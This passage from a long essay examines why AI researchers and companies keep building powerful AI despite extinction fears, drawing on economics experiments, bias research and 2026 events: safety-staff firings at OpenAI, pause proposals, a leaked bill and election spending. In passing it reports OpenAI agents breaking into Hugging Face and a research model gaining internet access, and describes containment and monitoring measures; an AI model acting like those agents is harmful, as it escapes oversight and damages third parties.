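
*k* = *d*/(*s* + *d*),

where *s* measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay and *d* how strongly employers' demand does. If *d* is 1 and *s* is 3, because plenty of people could do the work, *k* is 25%, and three-quarters of the work gets done without her. If *s* is only 0.25, *k* is 80%.

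The $100 million offers to some AI researchers suggest that good substitutes are rare. They also suggest that companies will pay very large sums to fill a gap, which makes *d* small and supports the replacement argument. But no salary can produce an experienced researcher within a few months, so a company usually replaces one by hiring from a competitor, which then has a gap to fill.

The researcher may also be more careful than her replacement would be. Suppose her extra care removes a fraction *b* of the danger that an ordinary person in her job would add. If she leaves, a fraction *k* of that danger disappears, because others do only part of the work she would have done. So she should stay only if *b* is greater than *k*. She has to remove more than a quarter of the danger when substitutes are plentiful and *k* is 25%, but more than 80% when *k* is 80%, which is a lot to expect of somebody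 whose job is making models more powerful. A safety researcher's position is different, because the job itself may reduce the danger.

This calculation leaves out the influence her leaving could have on colleagues. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said why, three of his former colleagues publicly supported what he had said about the company's fears. They might not have done so if he had stayed. Joseph Rotblat, who agreed to hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos, had no such influence.

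The replacement argument fits founders less well than employees. When Musk launched xAI, he added a competitor with its own money and chips rather than filling an existing job, and in most models of such races, extra competitors increase the danger. Some of xAI's people and chips would have gone to other companies if he had stayed out, but he surely added some resources to the race.

The argument that one person's participation makes no difference can hold for each person but fail for the group. In a 1975 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch by each taking one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bandit can say that nobody would notice the beans he took, but the villagers go hungry. Similarly, an AI company could replace any one of its engineers but would struggle to replace them all at once.

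### Mice and the replacement excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think their own choice makes little difference. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech had German students decide whether surplus laboratory mice would live. In the simplest version, a student could take €10 and have a mouse killed, or take nothing and have the researchers pay for it to live out its natural life. About 46% took the money.

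In other versions, a seller who controlled a mouse could bargain with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. With one seller and one buyer, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. With nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% were. When students decided alone, Falk and Szech would have had to offer nearly €50 to get a similar share to let the mouse die.

People often cite Falk and Szech's experiment as evidence that people excuse their own part by saying someone else would do it anyway, but it gives only weak support. A seller who refused in the larger market could expect the buyer to find another seller, so another mouse would probably die instead. In the market with a single pair, refusing definitely saved a mouse. The results from the two markets differ by only four percentage points, so something else must explain most of the gap between markets and lone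 decisions. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later argued in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* that the cause was repetition, since the traders had ten rounds in which to give in, while the students who decided alone chose once.

A later experiment, reported by Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), tested the excuse more directly. The researchers put students into groups of eight, each with eight mice. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Almost 60% of students took it, compared with a little under half when each decided alone about one mouse. The less likely students thought their own choice was to be decisive, the more willing they were to kill. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the mice with a donation to charity.

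A student in one of these groups could save the mice only if all seven others also refused the money. If 60% of people take it, all seven would refuse in about one group in 600. So roughly 40% of the students gave up €10 for almost no chance of saving the mice, even though they had the excuse that refusing would almost certainly change nothing.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir studied when people act more selfishly because someone else could take their place. Their subjects could take a selfish option, and in some versions of the experiment another person would get the same opportunity if they declined. The presence of a replacement made subjects more likely to be selfish when there was no existing shared norm that the selfish option was immoral, but had no effect when there was one.

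If the same is true outside the laboratory, the excuse should be more persuasive for building AI than for selling stolen organs. Very few surgeons would defend organ theft by saying that another surgeon would have done it. There is no comparable agreement that building stronger AI models is wrong, and many people in San Francisco consider it admirable. The experiment involved small sums and strangers, so it can't show how strong the excuse is for someone choosing a career, but it suggests that campaigners who want to weaken the excuse should try to establish a norm against the work.

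A norm against harmful deals may fail to prevent them even when most people follow it. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman found that moral restraint collapsed when each trader could make many harmful deals instead of one. In such a market, the least scrupulous traders can take all the business that others turn down.

### Why worried researchers say they stay

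*Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (Eth, 2023), written for the public days after the 2023 statement on extinction, lists seven reasons why people who feared AI kept working on it. Daniel Eth thought that confusion about this was leading people to almost conspiratorial theories about the signatories. He wanted neither to defend the researchers nor to criticise them. The second column of the table gives something that would count against each reason.

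| Reason for staying | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| My own research isn't dangerous | Companies use it to build stronger models |
| AGI is inevitable and will go better if I am involved | Leaving would slow the work, or I have no say in how careful the company is |
| AGI is still far away | Forecasts of a few years |
| Science is worth pursuing for its own sake | The experiment could wait until it is safer |
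| The benefits outweigh even a risk of extinction | Waiting would bring most of the benefits at less risk |
| AI reduces other catastrophic risks by more than it adds | The other risks are smaller than the one from AI |
| AGI is worth it even if humanity dies out | The AI might have no experiences, or might not value anything worthwhile |

The third reason is less plausible now than it was in 2023, when a researcher could still believe it. Someone like Evan Hubinger, who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, cannot use it. The first reason remains plausible for much of the field, because a statistician who proves a theorem about a small class of problems may publish at the same conference as OpenAI without helping the company at all.

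The blogger Sean Goedecke gives a version of the sixth reason on Eth's list, that an AI powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it. On this view, who builds the AI matters enormously, which leads to the second reason, that if somebody is going to build it, careful people should be in the lead.

The argument that careful people should be at the front of AI development assumes they can influence what their company does. Events at OpenAI in 2026 give evidence on both sides. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. But OpenAI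 then let an outside evaluator investigate the attack, which its own safety staff made possible. If everyone who was worried had already quit, the public might have learned much less.

### Errors that could make the danger look acceptable

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think people make too much of such calculations and that ordinary human error explains more. Inventors have often killed themselves by accident. Max Valier, an Austrian who built a rocket-powered car and gave hundreds of talks about travelling to Mars, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept that an engineer might expect AI to kill everyone whatever he does, and enjoy the money and attention in the meantime. They report that some people at AI companies say openly that the race is inevitable and that they may as well have fun.

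The comparisons with Valier and Midgley don't fit builders who admit the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore add other errors that could keep such people from being alarmed enough. Psychologists have studied most of these errors, though not in people who build AI.

#### Optimism about one's own project

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their undergraduate theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 56.

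The students were too optimistic even about their worst case, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that estimates of AI risk are too optimistic in the same way. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses the engineers' letters about the retaining wall, and says there is maybe a 20% chance of trouble. From such a person, 20% sounds like a number chosen to avoid alarming anyone.

The comparison with the planning fallacy is persuasive for alignment, since nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence. But the same fallacy would lead companies to expect superintelligence sooner than they can build it, which would leave more time for safety research than they expect. Whether the error increases the danger depends on whether people underestimate the work of alignment more than the work of building superintelligence.

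Overconfidence may also influence who starts a company. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Players decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The best-ranked entrants filled the available places and shared $50, every other entrant lost $10, and staying out cost nothing. With five more entrants than places, the total gains and losses cancelled out.

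More people entered when a quiz decided the ranking than when chance did. Groups who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter did worst, because so many of them entered that they lost money on average. Many entrants expected the others to lose money but thought they would do well themselves. They seem to have forgotten that the others had also volunteered because they were good at quizzes.

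A founder may think that most AI companies are reckless but that their own will be careful, and the other founders probably think the same about theirs. However, Don Moore and Daylian Cain found in 2007 that people enter too many contests on easy subjects and too few on hard ones, because they forget that a hard quiz is hard for everybody. Alignment looks like a hard subject, so overconfidence should attract founders to it only if they think they have found an easy solution. Yudkowsky and Soares say this happens, and that executives tend to fall in love with one big idea that seems to remove the engineering problems.

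#### Scope neglect

Yudkowsky and Soares accuse Dario Amodei of "a radical case of scope neglect" because he gives a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe but stresses the 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. In the best-known study of scope neglect, from the early 1990s, a team led by the economist William Desvousges asked people how much they would pay to cover oil ponds that were drowning migrating birds. People who read that 2,000 birds died each year offered an average of $80, compared with $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000.

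Other economists have criticised this study. Its questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the bird population, so respondents may have thought all three numbers were small. Richard Carson's 1997 review of the wider literature found that in most surveys people were willing to pay more for a larger benefit, though often not in proportion. Complete indifference to numbers is therefore rarer than the bird study suggests.

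Scope neglect also only partly explains why people keep building AI despite the warnings. It could stop someone from feeling that eight billion deaths are much worse than eight million, but people don't need a sense of large numbers to fear dying or losing a daughter. It should also make AI's benefits less attractive, since curing a disease in millions of strangers would hardly feel better than curing it in thousands.

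Yudkowsky suggested in 2006 that when people think about extinction, their judgment fails in a worse way than not being able to grasp the number of deaths. He had noticed that people who would never hurt a child might hear about the end of humanity and say that maybe the species doesn't deserve to survive. He and Soares think such people treat extinction as a story and don't picture their own friends dying. This claim, a version of the "missing mood" complaint, rests on their impressions of people they have met.

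#### Getting used to danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have become used to risk estimates that would horrify an engineer, because everyone around them discusses such estimates casually. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail within 50 years, and a 10% risk is 10,000 times higher than that limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development with anaesthesia. In the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients died from anaesthesia, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. David Hyman and Charles Silver, whom they quote, argue that anaesthetists had plenty of information but had grown used to a death rate that was excellent by the standards of medicine, and saw each death as an unavoidable tragedy. In the 1980s anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards, and Hyman and Silver say deaths fell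 more than a hundredfold.

The size of that improvement is disputed. In a 2002 review, the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse estimated that about 1 patient in 13,000 still died from causes related to anaesthesia, which would make the improvement much smaller. But if even part of the story is right, intelligent people who cared about their patients tolerated avoidable deaths for years because their colleagues did too.

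Getting used to AI risk would be stranger than getting used to the risks of anaesthesia, because anaesthetists could look back at thousands of operations in which the patient had woken up, whereas nobody has any experience of superintelligence. But AI companies have released models that outsiders called dangerous, and no catastrophe followed. NASA took false reassurance from a similar record before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals on earlier flights, but those shuttles came back, so managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Unlike those managers, AI executives already give very high estimates of the risk in public.

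#### Believing what it pays to believe

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues measured it in 1995 by giving pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for being close, and they tried to negotiate a settlement. When people learned their role before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% failed to settle.

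Even people with a financial incentive to be accurate read the evidence in their own favour once they had a side. A rough way to judge someone's belief about AI is therefore to check whether they held it before they stood to gain from it. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he had any such stake, which counts in favour of that belief. His argument that Anthropic makes the world safer deserves closer checking, because he has made it while owning a large share of the company.

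Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument from timing. They say that AI researchers now justify their work by arguing that China would otherwise develop the technology first, but that OpenAI's founders did not give this reason when they began in 2015. A reason that appeared years later can't have caused the founders' decision to start. It could still be a good reason to continue, since China's AI companies are much stronger now.

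### Keeping a clear conscience

People usually feel bad when they know they are doing harm. The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how they avoid this feeling, a process he called moral disengagement. People can tell themselves that the harm serves a higher purpose, give it a mild name, or compare it with something worse. They can say that someone in authority made the decision or that everyone involved shares the blame. They can also play down the consequences, blame the victims, or despise them.

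Most of these justifications have an obvious counterpart in AI. A researcher might say that the work will cure cancer, that a competitor is more reckless, or that the market leaves no choice. Despising the victims is less common, though some of Yudkowsky's acquaintances came close when they doubted that humanity deserved to survive.

Dividing a job makes it easier to share the blame. American prisons have divided executions, with one guard strapping down an arm and another a leg, so that nobody has to think of himself as the killer. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo surveyed 246 staff at three prisons in 2005. Execution team members were the most likely to justify the death penalty, deny personal responsibility and dehumanise the prisoners, while staff who comforted the prisoners and their families were the least likely.

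No single person builds a frontier model either. One employee cleans the training data, another makes the chips run faster, a third tests the model, and an executive decides whether to release it. Each can truthfully say that their part would be harmless without the others, which is the first reason on Eth's list.

The prison study can't show whether guards joined the execution teams because they already held these views or adopted them to live with the work. Using Bandura's list to judge people is also a problem, because sound justifications can match it too. A surgeon who cuts a patient open believes, correctly, that it serves a higher purpose and that the alternative is worse. Someone with an excellent reason for building AI would say many of the same things as someone with a guilty conscience.

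### What it can cost to object

Employees who decide that their company is wrong must still choose whether to say so. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

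A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable by human monitors. He says board members and executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

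OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information, and say the story damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

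OpenAI responded on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found" the three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

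According to Constantin, reports later in the month said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) said the company suspected them of revealing model designs, which they deny. It also noted that an OpenAI engineer had earlier been arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, so the company had reason to worry about its secrets.

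Outsiders can't settle who is right. Disappearing messages could have been used to hide something, or they could be an ordinary privacy setting. OpenAI has published no evidence, and the three have obvious reasons to describe their own conduct favourably. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was making them up as the investigation went along.

Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, other employees who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to say whether he had dismissed people for sharing safety information and to promise not to do so in the future.

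A similar dispute had occurred in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the influential case for racing China. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that he had written a memo about poor security and shared it with the board, and that the company told him it would not have fired him but for the memo. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI.

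When objectors leave or are forced out, the people who remain see more agreement around them. This can make a company calmer about danger even if nobody has changed their mind. Some OpenAI staff were still speaking up in July 2026, when 394 of them signed the letter about slowing automated AI development, according to Korbak and colleagues. But signing a letter with hundreds of others, in favour of rules for every company, is much safer than refusing an assignment alone.

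### Biases on the other side

People who warn about AI can make similar mistakes to people who build it. Someone who has predicted catastrophe for twenty years would look foolish if AI turned out to be safe, which may bias how they read the evidence. Safety organisations raise money from donors who are afraid. A campaigner who spends every evening with other campaigners can get used to a high p(doom) as easily as an engineer can.

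Knowing about biases doesn't protect people from them. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several common biases to people and asked how much these biases affected them. On average, people said they were less biased than others. Other psychologists repeated the study with larger samples in 2021 and got the same result. So a writer who can name every bias described in this literature may still notice them mainly in opponents.

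Yudkowsky and Soares come close to making their theory impossible to refute. They write that the people who really understood the danger of superintelligence "simply didn't start AI companies". If starting an AI company proves that a person didn't understand the danger, then even a founder who explained it well couldn't count as evidence against the theory.

The writer C. S. Lewis complained in the 1940s about people who assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining what led him to the error. His example was a man who believes he has a large bank balance. Someone has to check the man's sums to find out whether this is wishful thinking, and his psychology is worth examining only if the sums are wrong.

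The reasons builders give can sometimes be checked regardless of their motives. When a researcher says that someone else would do her job if she quit, other people can look at how hard such researchers are to replace, whether or not she finds the thought comforting. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the claim. Nobody outside Anthropic can see most of what it does to make its models safe, so the public has to rely partly on its leaders' word that the company reduces the danger, and those leaders have billions of dollars at stake.

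## Would the builders stop if their rivals stopped too?

Several heads of AI companies say they keep building because their competitors would not stop. If that is the reason, they should welcome a limit on everyone, because they could then stop without falling behind. People who build AI for the money, or because they think the benefits are worth the danger, should be less likely to welcome it.

| Main reason for building | Response to a limit on every company | Rules to push for |
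|---|---|---|
| Fear that rivals won't stop | Welcome it | Strict rules with reliable checks, even if they cost the company its lead |
| Profit | Resist it or shape it | Rules that cost competitors more, or that replace stricter ones |
| Belief that the benefits outweigh the risk | Refuse a long delay | Short delays that make AI much safer |

No government imposed a strict, binding limit on the companies in 2026, so nobody has fully tested whether they would stop if their rivals had to stop too. But that year their leaders and staff signed letters, drafted laws, paused some of their own work and spent heavily on elections.

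### What the builders asked for

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July and had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). It later reached 1,324 signatories, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

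*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the letter asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing therefore required very little of the companies. Still, a company that never meant to accept a slowdown would have no obvious reason to help build the tools for one.

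Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in the pause that Musk and others requested in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of that time. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

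His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Hassabis also backed the call. The heads of four competing companies had then said they would like to go more slowly, which is what we would expect if they were trapped in a race.

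*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on 29 September at a White House gathering hosted by President Trump. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, but Trump described it as "morally binding", and the companies are still responsible for policing themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". We can infer little about the companies' motives from their signatures, because a promise without penalties is nearly as easy to make for Meta and Nvidia, whose heads dismiss the fear of extinction, as for the companies that share it.

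#### The leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard for a danger nobody has seen before. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

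The profit explanation predicts that a company will ask for a slowdown in public while drafting a mild law in private. But a company frightened of AI might also draft a mild law if it thought Congress would reject a strong one, and it might offer to override state laws to win the votes of members who want a single national standard. The bill alone can't show which motive Anthropic had.

#### Slower, but not stopped

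At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a tougher law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block risky training. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

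Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return. He wanted companies to be liable for the harm their products cause, without a government body approving models in advance. Liability does little about the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. Sacks doesn't expect such disasters, and told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

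His charge is plausible for some of what Anthropic wants. In the summer the company did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei called instead for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the training of models on the output of stronger ones. A crackdown could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitations. Risk assessments and resident evaluators, however, would fall on the frontier companies, so a small start-up would not have to pay for them unless it caught up.

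Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. If every company and country stopped together, the first reason would no longer apply, but the other two would. By his account, rivalry explains Anthropic's speed, and the promise of abundance is part of why it builds AI at all. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

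### What they stopped without waiting for anyone

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August, about a month after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it would stop some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and gets rewards for success. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

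In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company described how that second pause ended. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a safety case and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

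These pauses disprove the strongest version of the race argument, that no company can ever stop first. OpenAI stopped for 11 days while its competitors carried on, and it survived. But a company that cared only about money might have done the same, since a model loose on the internet could expose it to lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI also kept selling during the pause. On 29 September, with its most capable models still on hold, it launched what Basu called a "sweeping slate of products", including a new personal assistant.

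That day Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

Anthropic has mainly given up time. It put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff, some very senior, from capabilities to safety work.

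The company's other new rule is a smaller sacrifice. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and took it as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The race explanation also predicts a gap between what a company does alone and what it asks of everyone, because a company that waits alone falls behind rivals who would otherwise be waiting too.

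Even 14 days overstates what the wait costs, because the rule covers only the new model and researchers can go on using the old one. If the new model would let them work *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

*w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

If the new model makes research a fifth faster, a 14-day wait delays the next model by a little over two days and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If it makes research ten times faster, the delays are about 13 and 81 days. So the wait matters most when AI is improving AI very quickly, which is what Amodei wants to restrain, but a 14-day rule can never delay the next model by more than two weeks. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the waiting period might grow.

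Investors did not seem to mind. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders would punish any delay. Competitors did not obviously follow. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' performance, although Hassabis had backed the call for a slower pace.

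### Where the election money went

Election spending shows which laws people in the AI industry will pay for. Much of it goes through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. CNBC (2026) found that by the end of June 2026, the two largest AI super PAC networks had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists the networks' main donors and Meta's separate committees.

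| Network | Main known donors | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman, $25 million | National AI rules that override state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit | Stronger oversight, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal safeguards |
| Meta's committees | Meta, at least $65 million | Influence on AI policy, mostly in the states |

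Leading the Future says it supports candidates who favour a "national regulatory framework". NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls that phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, which Congress twice declined to do in 2025. Public First opposes Leading the Future. Brad Carson and his former Republican colleague Chris Stewart lead Public First's nonprofit, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Carson is the former congressman who argued at the "Worthy Successor" symposium that AI should remain a tool. Amodei gave Public First another $1 million of his own money, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

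The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. These figures come from Sledge's analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future opposed Bores, and he lost the Democratic primary in June.

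Brockman's donation fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI's leaders want someone to restrain the whole industry. A state law like Bores's applies to OpenAI's American competitors too, so if Brockman felt trapped by them, he should have had little reason to fund its opponents. He might reply that a state can't bind China, or that 50 different laws would cause delay without adding safety. The $25 million was also a small sacrifice for someone with a stake of nearly $30 billion in OpenAI, like $250 to someone with $300,000. And he gave his own money, so the donation doesn't show what his colleagues want.

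Anthropic paid for the side that favours regulation, as you would expect of a company trapped in a race. But critics think the policies would also help Anthropic's business, according to Citation Needed, a project by the technology critic Molly White. White told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Campaigning for safety may also attract customers who worry about it.

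Leading the Future was cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million and still held $34 million, and only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested races, Bot Mutiny reported. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans these groups supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups put into competitive races went to losing candidates. But Democrats did well across the country, so many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost whatever they said about AI.

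### Why an agreement is hard to make

#### Competition law

If the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, they might be breaking the law. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes how cooperation on AI safety could conflict with it. An agreement to pause could count as a restriction of output, like oil producers agreeing to pump less. If each company promised to stay out of certain kinds of research, a court might see them as dividing up the market. The companies would also want to see one another's training and release plans to check that nobody was cheating, and rivals can use such information to avoid competing.

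A good motive may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had already chosen competition, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was harmful. AI companies that agreed to a pause would have to find a different argument or ask Congress for an exemption.

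Nobody knows how a court would treat a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. Felstead argues that this uncertainty can deter companies even if their fears are unfounded. In 2000, US agencies published guidelines on when competitors may work together, but withdrew them in 2024. Anthropic asked the government that year to say what kinds of safety cooperation were allowed, and Amodei still described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" in his September essay.

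Competition law doesn't stop any company from slowing down alone. American companies may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, even if it would reduce competition. So competition law can explain why the companies ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development instead of agreeing on a limit themselves, but it can't explain why some of their leaders and investors pay to defeat candidates who would regulate them.

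#### Checking that everyone complies

Training a model causes no explosion that a distant country could detect, so someone has to look inside the companies. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators there, and compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator could also confirm that a company was keeping its promise without revealing the company's plans to competitors, which would ease the legal problem.

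Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, assess its models and safety practices. The next month, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. Since METR published it anyway, its role is probably more than symbolic. But METR is there by invitation, and Anthropic could withdraw that invitation unless the law required the access.

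#### China

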